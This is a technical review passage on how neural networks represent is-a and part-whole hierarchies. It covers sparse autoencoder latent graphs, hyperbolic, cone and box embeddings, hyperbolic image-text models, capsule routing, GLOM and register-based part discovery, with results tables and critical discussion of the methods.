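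This is good evidence that the links are not arbitrary, but two concepts, such as cats and dogs, can be related without either being the parent of the other. Wittenmayer and colleagues also excluded workers who gave any random pair a score above 3. This removed careless answers, but it also guaranteed low scores for the random pairs, so the contrast with the linked pairs is partly a result of the exclusion rule.

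They tested direction separately by asking GPT-5.5 to judge 1,000 linked pairs:

| Judgement | Pairs |
|---|---:|
| At least one latent had no consistent meaning | 273 |
| Both were consistent, but neither was clearly the parent | 351 |
| Clear direction, same as in the graph | 300 |
| Clear direction, opposite to the graph | 76 |

Wittenmayer and colleagues report an accuracy of 80% (300 of the 376 pairs with a clear direction), but GPT-5.5 confirmed only 30% of all the sampled links. It saw only five images per latent, so some of the unclear pairs may still be valid, but the result does not support treating every link as a parent-child relation.

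One example suggests that the parent-child links can contain useful information. The researchers looked for the word closest to the dictionary vector of a latent for baked potatoes and found "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. When they added the vector of the latent's parent, "potatoes", they got the right name. A child in a nested dictionary may represent only what distinguishes it from its parent, so its vector can be misleading on its own.

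### A comparison on a language model

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, compared several designs on text representations from Gemma-2-2B. One was their own AG-SAE, which chooses a complete set of parents for each latent and then uses the resulting graph in further training. A latent can have no parents, one or several. They checked whether links held on new text, whether the child improved the reconstruction beyond what its parents contributed, and whether a language model judged the relation meaningful from descriptions of the latents. For links with one parent, the results were:

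| Design | First-letter absorption | Held on new text | Child added information | Judged meaningful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AG-SAE | 9% | 100% | 97% | 77% |
| Ordinary SAE, graph added later | 51% | 72% | 76% | 69% |
| Forest HSAE | 10% | 93% | 92% | 57% |
| Nested-dictionary Matryoshka, graph added later | 13% | 60% | 66% | 30% |
| Tree SAE | 5% | 25% | 24% | 23% |

As in the image test, an ordinary SAE had more meaningful links than several designs built for hierarchy. Tree SAE had the least absorption but the worst links. Shen and colleagues attribute its low absorption partly to having fewer active latents. This explanation is doubtful because Chanin and colleagues found that absorption rises when fewer latents are active.

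Tree SAE's result contrasts with the tests by Cao and colleagues, in which it had more valid parent-child pairs than the other methods. Its gate prevents children from firing without their parents, so the failures on new text must have another cause. One possible cause is that Tree SAE reassigns inactive children without regard to meaning, which could produce weak links. Shen and colleagues also trained Tree SAE on a different model, and its settings may have suited that model less well.

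AG-SAE selects links partly by how reliably parents fire with a child and how much the child adds. Two of the three checks measure similar things, so its lead on the checks is not fully independent evidence. The judgements of meaning played no part in selecting links, so they are fairer evidence, and on them AG-SAE beat the ordinary SAE by only 8 percentage points. AG-SAE also gave parents to just 23% of its latents. The checks measure what share of the proposed links are good, but not how many true links each design missed.

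Word pairs with known relations could replace the language model as judge. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) uses 1,000 WordNet pairs for each of several relations, including synonyms, antonyms and is-a pairs (a word and a more general term), and 1,000 unrelated pairs. Comparing a method's results on is-a pairs with its results on synonyms and antonyms would show whether it finds is-a relations or only related words.

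Shen and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial data with 24 concepts, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. AG-SAE recovered every set of parents. Forest HSAE and Tree SAE can't represent a concept with two parents, and even among the eight concepts with one parent, they recovered the parent of only two. The data followed AG-SAE's assumption that a child appears only when all its parents do, so the test favoured AG-SAE.

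In the language model, one AG-SAE latent for "appellant" had three parents, which represented phrases about appeals courts, words such as "appeal", and the parties to a lawsuit. All three parents were active together at 448 positions, and the child fired at 442 of them. The child fired at only 484 positions in total, so it fired almost exactly where its parents overlapped. Like the earlier "blue square" latent, it may represent a combination of properties rather than a lower level of a taxonomy.

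## Embedding methods that build in is-a relations

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for a hierarchy in vectors that a network has already computed. They can also train the vectors, or embeddings, so that is-a relations have a geometric meaning from the start. For example, general concepts might lie near the centre of the space, or the region for "owl" might lie inside the region for "bird".

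### Why trees fit badly in flat space

A binary tree has twice as many nodes at each level as at the level above. Suppose we draw one on a flat page, with the root at the centre and each level on a circle one unit further out. Level 10 has 1,024 nodes, but its circle is only 2π × 10 ≈ 63 units long, so neighbouring nodes are 0.06 apart. Unrelated nodes are much closer together than a parent and its child. Level 11 has twice as many nodes on a circle that is only 10% longer.

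Extra dimensions help because the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as its radius to the power d. Increasing the radius from 10 to 11 multiplies the volume by 1.1² = 1.21 in two dimensions, but by 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 in 50 dimensions. A deep enough tree will still run out of room in any fixed number of dimensions, but a tree of moderate depth may fit.

Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature, so it has much more room far from the centre than flat space does. In a hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, a circle of radius r has length 2π sinh r, which grows exponentially. At radius 10 the length is about 69,200, or 68 units for each of the 1,024 nodes on level 10 of a binary tree.

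The Poincaré ball is a map of hyperbolic space that fits inside a ball of radius 1. The distance between two points is

$$d(\mathbf u,\mathbf v)=\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(1+\frac{2\,\lVert\mathbf u-\mathbf v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert\mathbf u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert\mathbf v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

For two points 0.1 apart on the map, the formula gives a distance of arcosh(1.02) = 0.20 if one is at the centre. If both are 0.99 from the centre, it gives arcosh(51.5) = 4.63, which is 23 times as large.

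Distances near the rim also behave like distances in a tree, where the path between two leaves on different main branches passes through the root. The points (0.99, 0) and (0, 0.99) are 9.9 apart, and the route through the centre is only slightly longer, at 10.6. In Euclidean distance, the direct route is 1.40 and the route through the centre is 1.98.

### Poincaré embeddings

Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, placed 82,115 WordNet nouns in such a ball. They trained on 743,241 is-a pairs, including indirect ones such as owl and animal. For each pair (u, v), the loss is

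$$-\log\frac{e^{-d(\mathbf u,\mathbf v)}}{\sum_{v'\in N(u)}e^{-d(\mathbf u,\mathbf v')}}$$

N(u) contains u and the nouns that have no is-a link to u. Training uses a sample of ten of these unlinked nouns for each linked pair. The loss is low when linked nouns are closer together than unlinked ones.

Distance is symmetric, so the loss does not specify which noun in a pair is more general. General nouns move towards the centre anyway. "Bird" has to be close to "owl", "sparrow" and many other nouns that should be far apart, and only a point nearer the centre is close to all of them.

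To test the result, Nickel and Kiela checked whether each noun's linked nouns were closer to it than its unlinked ones. The score is mean average precision, which is 100% if every linked noun comes first. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, repeated the experiment with the original code and got very different results for flat space:

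| Dimensions | Poincaré, 2017 | Poincaré, repeated | Flat, 2017 | Flat, repeated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 82.3% | 85.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 85.1% | 88.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 89.1% | 8.7% | 11.2% |
| 50 | 86.0% | 89.3% | 14.0% | 88.9% |
| 100 | 85.7% | 89.2% | 16.2% | 91.7% |
| 200 | 87.0% | 89.3% | 16.8% | 92.2% |

Nickel and Kiela have said that a regularisation method lowered their original scores for flat space. Bansal and Benton suspect that the method kept the flat vectors inside a ball of radius 1, a limit that hyperbolic vectors need but flat ones do not. When they imposed this limit on 100-dimensional flat vectors, the score fell to about 12%, compared with 92.3% for a limit of 5.

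Hyperbolic space therefore has a large advantage at 20 dimensions or fewer and none at 100 or more. Language models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they have no obvious need for curved space to store a taxonomy like WordNet's. Nickel and Kiela also reported a large advantage in predicting links left out of training, but Bansal and Benton did not repeat that test.

Other methods have since matched or beaten Poincaré embeddings on WordNet. *Graph Embedding with Shifted Inner Product Similarity and Its Improved Approximation Capability* (2018) describes a method that adds a learned offset for each noun to an ordinary dot product. On 4,027 animal nouns, the method did better than Poincaré embeddings in 2 and 20 dimensions and about as well in 5 and 10. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) represents each concept by a matrix instead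 of a vector, and reports that the matrices reconstruct WordNet better than 10-dimensional hyperbolic vectors do. That comparison is uneven, because each matrix contains many more numbers than one of those vectors.

### Orders, cones and boxes

A distance can show that owl and bird are related, but not which is the parent. Three other kinds of embedding replace distance with a test that has a direction:

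| Embedding | An owl is a bird if | General concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Order | every coordinate of owl is at least as large as bird's | lie near the origin |
| Cone | owl lies in a cone that opens outwards from bird | lie near the origin |
| Box | owl's box lies inside bird's box | have large boxes |

Ivan Vendrov and colleagues proposed the coordinate test in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language* (2015). Suppose that bird is at (2, 1), owl at (3, 1) and fish at (1, 2). An owl is a bird, because 3 ≥ 2 and 1 ≥ 1. A fish is not, because 1 < 2. *Hierarchical Density Order Embeddings* (2018) gives the penalty for a pair that should pass the test:

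$$E=\big\lVert\max(0,\ \mathbf x_{\text{general}}-\mathbf x_{\text{specific}})\big\rVert^2$$

The penalty E is 0 for owl and bird and 1 for fish and bird. Training on only true pairs could bring every penalty to zero by placing all concepts at the same point. *Learning Representations For Images With Hierarchical Labels* (2020) describes the usual remedy of including false pairs and penalising them when E is too small.

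The coordinate test allows a concept to have two parents. If instrument is at (2, 0) and furniture is at (0, 2), a piano at (2, 2) counts as both. But the test cannot rule out overlap between categories, because a point at (2, 2) also counts as both a bird and a fish in the example above.

Octavian Ganea and colleagues proposed entailment cones in 2018. In the flat version, the cone at a point **x** has a half-angle of arcsin(R/‖**x**‖), where R is a constant, so it narrows as concepts become more specific. With R = 0.5 and bird at (1, 0), the half-angle is 30°. The line from bird to an owl at (2, 0.3) is 17° from the outward direction, so the owl is inside the cone, while a trout at (1.2, 0.6) is outside at 72°.

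Box embeddings, which Luke Vilnis and colleagues introduced in 2018, can also express degrees of overlap. If a box's volume stands for the probability of a concept, the overlap between two boxes gives a conditional probability:

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{\text{volume of the overlap of }A\text{ and }B}{\text{volume of }B}$$

Consider three boxes in a square with sides of length 1:

| Concept | Horizontal range | Vertical range | Volume |
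|---|---|---|---:|
| Bird | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Owl | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Nocturnal animal | 0.35 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.39 |

The owl box lies inside the bird box, so P(bird | owl) = 0.04/0.04 = 1 and P(owl | bird) = 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. The owl and nocturnal boxes overlap in an area of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, so P(nocturnal | owl) = 0.03/0.04 = 0.75. If a fish box did not overlap the bird box, P(bird | fish) would be 0.

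Boxes can therefore represent the judgements Hampton collected about furniture. The chair box can lie mostly inside the furniture box, with the car-seat box in the part of the chair box that sticks out. A strict order cannot represent this, because if car seats are chairs and chairs are furniture, then car seats must be furniture. But boxes can be harder to train, because two boxes that do not touch still have no overlap after a small move.

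### Images and captions

Desai, Nickel and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations*, applied cones to photographs and captions. Like CLIP, their model MERU has an image encoder and a text encoder. CLIP is trained to place each image close to its caption and far from other captions. MERU does this with hyperbolic distance and adds a second loss that treats the caption as the parent of the image, because a caption such as "a white horse" describes many photographs, each with details the caption leaves out.

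For a caption **x** and an image **y**, the entailment loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \text{angle}(\mathbf x,\mathbf y)-\omega(\mathbf x)\big),\qquad \omega(\mathbf x)=\arcsin\frac{0.2}{\sqrt c\,\lVert\mathbf x\rVert}$$

The angle at **x** is between the outward direction and the path to **y**. The space has curvature −c, which the model learns. The loss is zero if the image is inside the caption's cone.

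Desai and colleagues trained MERU and CLIP on 12 million image-caption pairs and tested both on zero-shot classification, in which a model picks the class name that best matches an image without training on labelled examples. On ImageNet, the largest MERU was right 38.8% of the time and the largest CLIP 38.4%. The gap was wider when they limited the embeddings to 64 numbers (32.3% against 30.2%), which is consistent with the volume argument.

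Pal, van Spengler and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Entailment Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models*, added cropped regions of the photographs and the phrases that describe them. Their model, HyCoCLIP, treats a crop as the parent of the whole photograph. A crop of an owl can stand for the general concept "contains an owl", and a photograph of an owl in a barn is a special case of that concept. The entailment loss covers four pairs, with the parent first: phrase and crop, caption and photograph, crop and photograph, and phrase and caption. The model represents the part-whole relation between a region and a photograph as if it were an is-a relation.

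HyCoCLIP's gain was larger than MERU's. With 20.5 million image-caption pairs and the smaller of two image encoders, accuracy on ImageNet was:

| Model | Trained without crops | Trained with crops |
|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| MERU | 35.4% | 35.0% |
| HyCoCLIP | – | 41.7% |

With the larger encoder, HyCoCLIP scored 45.8% and CLIP 40.6%. Adding the crops to the training data did not help CLIP or MERU, so the gain comes from how HyCoCLIP uses them. Training the larger HyCoCLIP took 73 hours, compared with 45 for CLIP.

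### How much the curvature contributes

HyCoCLIP differs from CLIP in both its losses and its geometry. To separate their effects, Byrman, Das and colleagues trained flat versions of MERU, HyCoCLIP and two later designs with the same losses (*How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, 2026). Across two encoder sizes, the flat version had better average classification scores in six of eight comparisons and better retrieval scores in seven, though all the differences were small. The flat models also placed captions and images at nearly the same distances from the centre.

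The hyperbolic models were almost flat. All of them reached the lowest curvature their designers allowed, c = 0.1, within the first tenth of training. When Byrman and colleagues removed the step that maps the encoder's output into curved space, HyCoCLIP's average accuracy with the smaller encoder went from 23.80% to 23.78%. They trained on only three million images, but removing the step also made no difference in released MERU and HyCoCLIP models trained on much more data.

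*Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) explains how this widens the cones. How curved the space is at a point depends on the product √c‖**x**‖. In seven released models, this product never exceeded 0.37 for images, a value at which curvature distorts distances by about 2%. For captions, it was often near or below 0.2. The formula gives a cone with a half-angle of 30° at 0.4, but the half-angle reaches its maximum of 90° at 0.2 or below. The cone then covers half the space, so an image can satisfy the entailment loss without the caption being any more general than other captions.

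Training can reach this state by lowering the curvature c, which widens every cone at once and so reduces the entailment loss without organizing any concepts into a hierarchy. Unlike the order-embedding loss with false pairs, the entailment loss in MERU and HyCoCLIP does not penalize cones for including concepts that don't belong in them. In the training runs that Kim and colleagues examined, the entailment loss pushed the curvature down the whole time the curvature was falling. Removing this loss slowed the fall but did not stop it, so the loss cannot be the only cause.

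*HyperVis* (2026), a model for relations between objects, is a counter-example. It has an extra loss that keeps the curvature high. On SugarCrepe, which tests whether a model can tell a correct caption from a slightly altered one, it scored 79.9%, compared with 75.4% for its flat version. When the researchers accidentally left out the extra loss, the curvature collapsed. Hyperbolic geometry may therefore help if training keeps the model in the curved part of the space, but this is a single comparison on one benchmark.

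### Whether ordinary CLIP already orders concepts

An entailment loss may not be necessary if CLIP also places general captions closer to the centre of its space than specific ones. Desai and colleagues tested this by moving from an image's vector to the centre in 50 steps and finding the nearest caption at each step. CLIP's vectors all have length 1, so they used the average of all its training vectors, rescaled to length 1, as the centre. For a photograph of the Brooklyn Bridge, they found "photo of brooklyn bridge, new york", then "new york city" and "new york". For many other images, they found one caption or none before reaching the centre.

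Ordinary training could produce a rough order of this kind, because a caption that fits many different photographs has to be close to all of them, which puts it near their average. But in CLIP, the captions' distances from the centre overlapped with the images', whereas in MERU the captions were clearly closer to the centre.

MERU's paths had more steps, but the steps did not always follow is-a relations. The path for a photograph of a white horse went through "equine", "equestrian", "beauty", "female" and "fluffy". The entailment loss trained MERU to put captions nearer the centre than images, so the separation between captions and images shows only that the training worked.

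Kim and colleagues applied a stricter test to class names, checking whether the names of 100 narrow classes in CIFAR-100, an image collection, had longer vectors than the names of their broader categories. In the medium-sized hyperbolic models, the narrower name had the longer vector in 35–61% of pairs, no more than when they paired names at random. For CLIP's vectors before rescaling, this was true of 44–51% of pairs, and only one of the three model sizes did slightly better than its random baseline. The test could reliably detect only effects of about 13.5 percentage points or more, so a weaker tendency may exist. They also found a small difference in vector length between general and specific names within branches in MERU.

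A taxonomy is more likely to be encoded in the angles between vectors than in their lengths. Kim and colleagues predicted distances in a concept tree from these angles, and adding differences in length did not detectably improve the prediction. However, angles can show that owls and sparrows are related, but not that either is a kind of bird.

### Hierarchical concept embedding and pursuit

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, use a taxonomy to explain how a model classifies an image. They leave the vision-language model unchanged and start from its vectors for the concepts in a given tree, such as WordNet. Their dictionary contains the difference between each concept and its parent. A cat is then a sum along the path from the root:

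$$\mathbf a_{\text{cat}}=\mathbf a_{\text{animal}}+(\mathbf a_{\text{mammal}}-\mathbf a_{\text{animal}})+(\mathbf a_{\text{cat}}-\mathbf a_{\text{mammal}})$$

Because the dictionary contains the differences between each concept and its parent, the explanation for a photograph of a cat has to include the levels above "cat". If the dictionary contained the concepts themselves, the shortest explanation would be "cat" alone.

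Ordinary matching pursuit can choose any vector in the dictionary, so it may pick "vehicle" for a cat. The hierarchical version looks for vectors that form a path from the root. Nguyen and colleagues prove that such a path can be recovered under certain conditions, including that each concept's descendants lie in a narrow cone around it and that siblings' cones do not overlap. They also want the difference between a child's vector and its parent's to be at a right angle to the parent's, as in the geometry that Park and colleagues reported for language models.

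These right angles require at least L + b − 1 dimensions, where L is the depth of the tree and b is its branching factor. For WordNet, Nguyen and colleagues use a depth of 14 and a maximum of 25 children per node, which gives 38 dimensions. CLIP's vectors have 768, so flat space again has enough dimensions.

In their tests, the method identified the concepts in an image more accurately than other sparse methods and classified images about as well. With few training examples, it classified images better than the other interpretable methods. This is evidence that a correct taxonomy is useful prior knowledge. A tree similarly helped Jenatton and colleagues fill in missing pixels. But the method assumes that the true concepts form one path, so it cannot place the concept "piano" under two parent concepts.

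### What a good fit shows

All of these methods receive some of the structure they later display. Nickel and Kiela trained on WordNet's links and tested whether the vectors reproduced them. MERU's training treats each caption as more general than its image, HyCoCLIP's also treats each crop as more general than the full photograph, and Nguyen and colleagues start with the whole tree. A good fit therefore shows that the geometry suits a tree, but not that photographs or text contain one.

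Even the advantage of hyperbolic space in few dimensions is not specific to taxonomies. Nickel and Kiela also found it in networks of scientists linked by coauthorship. In a network of 5,242 scientists, 10-dimensional Poincaré vectors reconstructed the links with a score of 0.99, compared with 0.52 for flat vectors. In 100 dimensions, both scored above 0.99. They suggest that such networks have hidden hierarchies, but coauthorship links are not is-a relations.

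How well cones perform depends on the direction of the links. *Hyperbolic Disk Embeddings for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2019) tests them on WordNet's nouns and on the same nouns with every link reversed, so that concepts have many parents and few children. Reversing the links lowered the best score for cones from 93.8% to 75.8%. Such comparisons show which shapes a method can represent, and could help a researcher choose between shapes for data whose structure is unknown.

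Embeddings trained on text without a taxonomy are better evidence about the data. *Skip-gram word embeddings in hyperbolic space* (2018) describes earlier work in which another group built a network of words that occur together and embedded it with Nickel and Kiela's method. The resulting embeddings were better than ordinary flat word vectors at detecting is-a relations, but no better at measuring similarity. But the flat vectors were trained with a different method, so the improvement may not be due to the curvature.

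Researchers can also supply a hierarchy through labels, without any special geometry. Peterson and colleagues started with a classifier trained only on narrow labels and retrained its last block on both narrow and basic-level labels. Its representations then formed the same kind of clear hierarchy as those of the classifier trained only on basic-level labels.

### Reading the axes

The individual axes of a Poincaré embedding have no meaning. Rotating the whole ball leaves every distance unchanged, so training does not favour one set of axes over another. A person can read a concept's distance from the centre as a measure of its generality, and can inspect its neighbours. In the released image-text models, however, the test on class names showed that this distance is unreliable for individual concepts.

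The axes matter more in order and box embeddings, because their is-a tests compare one coordinate at a time, so a rotation would change the results. An axis might represent a property such as living in water, but the training losses do not require this. The axes are also unlabeled, so someone would have to work out what an axis means from the concepts that have high values on it.

Only the dictionary of Nguyen and colleagues comes with labels, since each vector is the difference between two named concepts. The meaning of each difference is less certain. They suggest that polar bear minus bear could represent white fur, but it could equally represent snow or the Arctic. One test would be whether photographs of white rabbits indoors also have a large component along that vector.

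## Network designs that build in part-whole structure

Unlike is-a links, part-whole links differ from one photograph to the next, so a designer cannot fix them before training. A picture of an owl on a branch and a picture of two cars need different parse trees, but a network has the same units and connections for both. It cannot add new neurons for each wing the way a program that parses sentences creates a new node in memory for each phrase. Geoffrey Hinton, who has worked on this problem since the 1970s, has proposed two designs to address it, capsules and GLOM.

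### Capsules and routing by agreement

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) describes a fixed network that selects a parse tree from its own capsules for each image. A capsule is a small group of neurons that stands for one kind of part or whole. It outputs a vector whose length, always below 1, is the probability that the part or whole is present. The vector's direction represents the pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties. The network assigns each active capsule a parent in the layer above, and these assignments form the tree.

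The choice depends on votes. Capsule i multiplies its output **u**ᵢ by a learned matrix to get a vote **û**ᵢⱼ, which predicts the pose of whole j. For example, the pose of a wing suggests where the bird's body should be and which way it should face. If several parts vote for the same pose, they probably belong to the same whole. Routing by agreement repeats four steps:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}},\qquad \mathbf s_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\hat{\mathbf u}_{ij},\qquad \mathbf v_j=\frac{\lVert\mathbf s_j\rVert}{1+\lVert\mathbf s_j\rVert^2}\;\mathbf s_j,\qquad b_{ij}\leftarrow b_{ij}+\hat{\mathbf u}_{ij}\cdot\mathbf v_j$$

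Here cᵢⱼ is the share of part i's output that goes to whole j. All the b values start at 0, so each part first divides its output equally among the wholes. The third step keeps the length of the whole's output **v**ⱼ below 1, and the fourth raises the share sent to any whole whose output agrees with the part's vote.

Suppose the parts are a wing and a tail, which could belong to a bird or an aeroplane. For a bird, they vote for the same pose. For an aeroplane, they vote for different poses:

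| | Bird | Aeroplane |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wing's vote | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Tail's vote | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Sum of half of each vote | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Output | (0.80, 0) | (0.47, 0.47) |
| Length of output | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Agreement with each vote | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| New share of each part | 66% | 34% |
| Length of output with the new shares | 0.87 | 0.48 |

After one round, both parts lean towards the bird, and the aeroplane has become less likely. Further rounds continue in the same direction.

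Sabour and colleagues trained a network with 1,152 low-level capsules and one capsule for each of the ten digits. They compared it with an ordinary convolutional network on handwritten digits:

| Error on | Capsule network | Convolutional network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single digits (MNIST) | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| Pairs of overlapping digits | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| Stretched or rotated digits, after training without them | 21% | 34% |

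Routing mattered most for overlapping digits. With one round, in which every part divides its output equally, the error on them was 7.5%, so most of the improvement came from the later rounds. On single digits, using three rounds instead of one lowered the error only from 0.29% to 0.25%.

The digit capsules were also partly interpretable. When Sabour and colleagues changed one of a capsule's 16 numbers and had the network redraw the digit, the stroke became thicker or the loop of a 6 changed size. This shows what the vector for a whole digit represents, but not that the low-level capsules represent strokes or other parts. The training labels covered only whole digits, and the tree had only one layer of links.

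### Why capsules did not produce part trees

A deeper capsule network could in principle represent parts of parts. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, trained 121 capsule architectures of different sizes and checked whether such trees appeared. They measured how much each capsule's choice of parent varied between images. A capsule scores 0 if it always divides its output in the same way. It scores 1 if it always picks a single parent and picks every possible parent equally often. In a five-layer network for handwritten digits, the averages were:

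| Layer | Capsules that still respond, out of 16 | Variation in routing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16.0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 0.38 |

Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that the routing is almost static, so the trees carry little information about the particular image. The routing varied even less on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

A correct tree can still get a low score. In a network trained only on birds, a beak capsule should always be assigned to the same parent, but the same strokes occur in many digits, so we would expect assignments to vary more in a digit network. The other findings are clearer evidence of a problem. More than half of the capsules in layers 3 and 4 had stopped responding to any image, which Mitterreiter and colleagues attribute to a training signal that becomes too weak to reactivate them. The lengths of the capsules'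 outputs also changed when the digit was rotated or stretched, although only their directions should have changed.

Capsules have also done poorly on larger problems. By 2023, the best capsule network classified about 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 90% for the best convolutional networks and transformers. Mitterreiter and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that adding layers did not make capsule networks more accurate, and that removing the routing made them better at recognising distorted digits. Levi and van der Wilk's finding that a capsule network has difficulty identifying the parts may explain some of these failures.

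### GLOM

A capsule network needs separate neurons for every kind of part. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), Hinton proposed a design called GLOM that avoids this. GLOM divides the image into locations and gives each one a column of vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy. A node in the parse tree is a group of locations that share the same vector at one level, which Hinton calls an island of agreement.

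In the following example, each word stands for a vector:

| Level | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | owl | owl | owl | barn |
| Part | wing | wing | head | door |

The object level has an island for the owl that covers locations 1 to 3. The level below has separate islands for the wing and the head, so these are the owl's parts. A photograph of a car would produce different islands in the same network, because any column can hold any vector. Two owls side by side would merge into one island unless their vectors differed slightly, for instance because of their poses.

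GLOM was a proposal without a working system. *Agglomerator*, described below, shows how such islands can form. At each step, it updates the vector **l** at level k of a column by averaging four terms:

$$\mathbf l^{k}_{t}=\mathrm{avg}\big(\omega_1\mathbf l^{k}_{t-1},\ \omega_2N_{\text{up}}(\mathbf l^{k-1}_{t-1}),\ \omega_3N_{\text{down}}(\mathbf l^{k+1}_{t-1}),\ \omega_4A^{k}_{t-1}\big)$$

The first term is the vector's previous value. The next two are predictions from the levels below and above, made by small networks that all columns share. The last is an average of the vectors at the same level in other columns, with more weight on similar vectors. The ω values are learned weights.

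The last term draws similar columns together. Suppose three columns each hold a single number, 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0, and the weight between values a and b is proportional to e²ᵃᵇ. After one round of averaging, they hold 0.90, 0.87 and −0.92, so the first two have nearly merged while the third remains separate.

### Implementations of GLOM

*Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) tried the idea on a small scale, with ellipses as the parts. Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, built Agglomerator for ordinary image classification. It divides a 32 × 32 image into 64 columns and runs six update steps. The training labels name only the class of the whole image, so any parts have to emerge by themselves. Its errors were:

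| Images | Agglomerator | Capsule network |
|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST digits | 0.30% | 0.25% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 7.43% | 6.38% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 11.15% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100, a hundred classes | 40.97% | 82.0% |

Agglomerator performs much better with a hundred classes, although it has about ten times as many parameters. A large transformer with extensive pre-training had an error of only 6.75% on CIFAR-100.

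The evidence for a part hierarchy is a set of pictures in which neighbouring columns agree little at the lowest level and form small islands at the middle levels. At the top level, one island covers the object and another covers the background. Garau and colleagues did not compare the islands with labelled parts, so a middle-level island might be a dog's head or a patch of similar colour. The accuracy results also don't show that the islands matter, since the error in a shorter training run on CIFAR-10 was 12.8% with attention between columns and 12.7% without it.

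Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*, report accuracy at each level, but their hierarchy comes from labels. They defined five levels for photographs of faces from the CelebA-HQ collection and trained a separate classifier for each. The network has to keep a stable angle between the vector for a part and the vector for its whole, which they call a canonical lock. They give accuracy for a single face:

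| Level | Number of classes | Labels for a pixel on the left eyebrow | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 11 | Left eyebrow | 91.9% |
| 2 | 7 | Eyebrows | 90.0% |
| 3 | 5 | Upper face | 91.6% |
| 4 | 3 | Face | 96.9% |
| 5 | 2 | Face | 98.2% |

The drop from level 1 to level 2 shows that the levels do not always agree. Level 2 only merges classes from level 1, so a pixel correctly labelled "left eyebrow" should also count as "eyebrows". At least 1.9% of the pixels must be right at level 1 and wrong at level 2. High scores are easier to reach at the top of the hierarchy because there are fewer classes to confuse.

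Modi and Rawat say that their network can learn from one training image and generalise to a whole test set, but they leave the measurements to a later paper. Every face in the experiment has the same tree of labels, and only the position, size and presence of the parts vary. Even good results would therefore not show whether the network can find a different tree for each image, which was the original problem.

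### Finding parts without part labels

Other recent designs discover parts without any list of what the parts should be. Yang, Neskovic and colleagues (2026), in *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers*, changed how a vision transformer shares information. In an ordinary one, every patch of the image can attend directly to every other patch. In theirs, patches communicate only through a small set of extra vectors called registers. At each layer:

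1. Each register collects information from the patches.
2. The registers exchange information with each other.
3. Each patch receives information back from the registers.

There are fewer registers than patches, so each register has to summarise many patches, and after training it tends to match one region of the image. Yang and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet photographs, without labels, to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same photograph. They then mapped the parts by assigning each patch to its most similar register.

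They compared these maps with labelled regions in five image collections. The score is the same ratio of overlap to combined area as in Network Dissection, averaged over labels. PartImageNet is the collection with labelled object parts:

| Model | Number of regions | PartImageNet | Average of all five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv3, an ordinary vision transformer | 12 | 32.6% | 26.4% |
| AdaSlot, in which slots compete for regions | 33 | 30.7% | 27.5% |
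| Register network | 12 | 41.1% | 32.1% |
| Register network | 33 | 46.9% | 37.3% |
| Register network | 192 | 48.8% | 39.5% |

Yang and colleagues report a lead of 12 percentage points over AdaSlot, but this compares 192 registers with AdaSlot's 33 slots. With 33 each, the lead is still large, at about 10 points. The scoring also allows several predicted regions to count towards the same label, so splitting a wing into pieces does not lower the score. When only one region could count towards each label, a smaller register network's score on PartImageNet fell from 45.7% to 30.8%.

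Yang and colleagues also built a dictionary of recurring parts from the registers. One entry responds to wheels on different vehicles, and a picture of Pegasus activates separate entries for a four-legged animal's head, its body and a bird's wing. Most entries correspond less clearly to a single part. The average purity, which measures how consistently an entry matches one labelled part, was 0.32, compared with 0.15 for a random baseline. The registers also form a flat set, so the network doesn't represent a beak as part of a head.

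*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) presents IsoPartFormer, a model with two levels of parts. It first separates the object from the background, then learns six coarse parts and 16 sub-parts, each inside one coarse part. Training uses class labels, such as bird species, but no part labels. The designers fix the number of parts at each level, while the model learns where they are and which sub-parts to find. The six coarse parts are the same for all images, though some can be absent.

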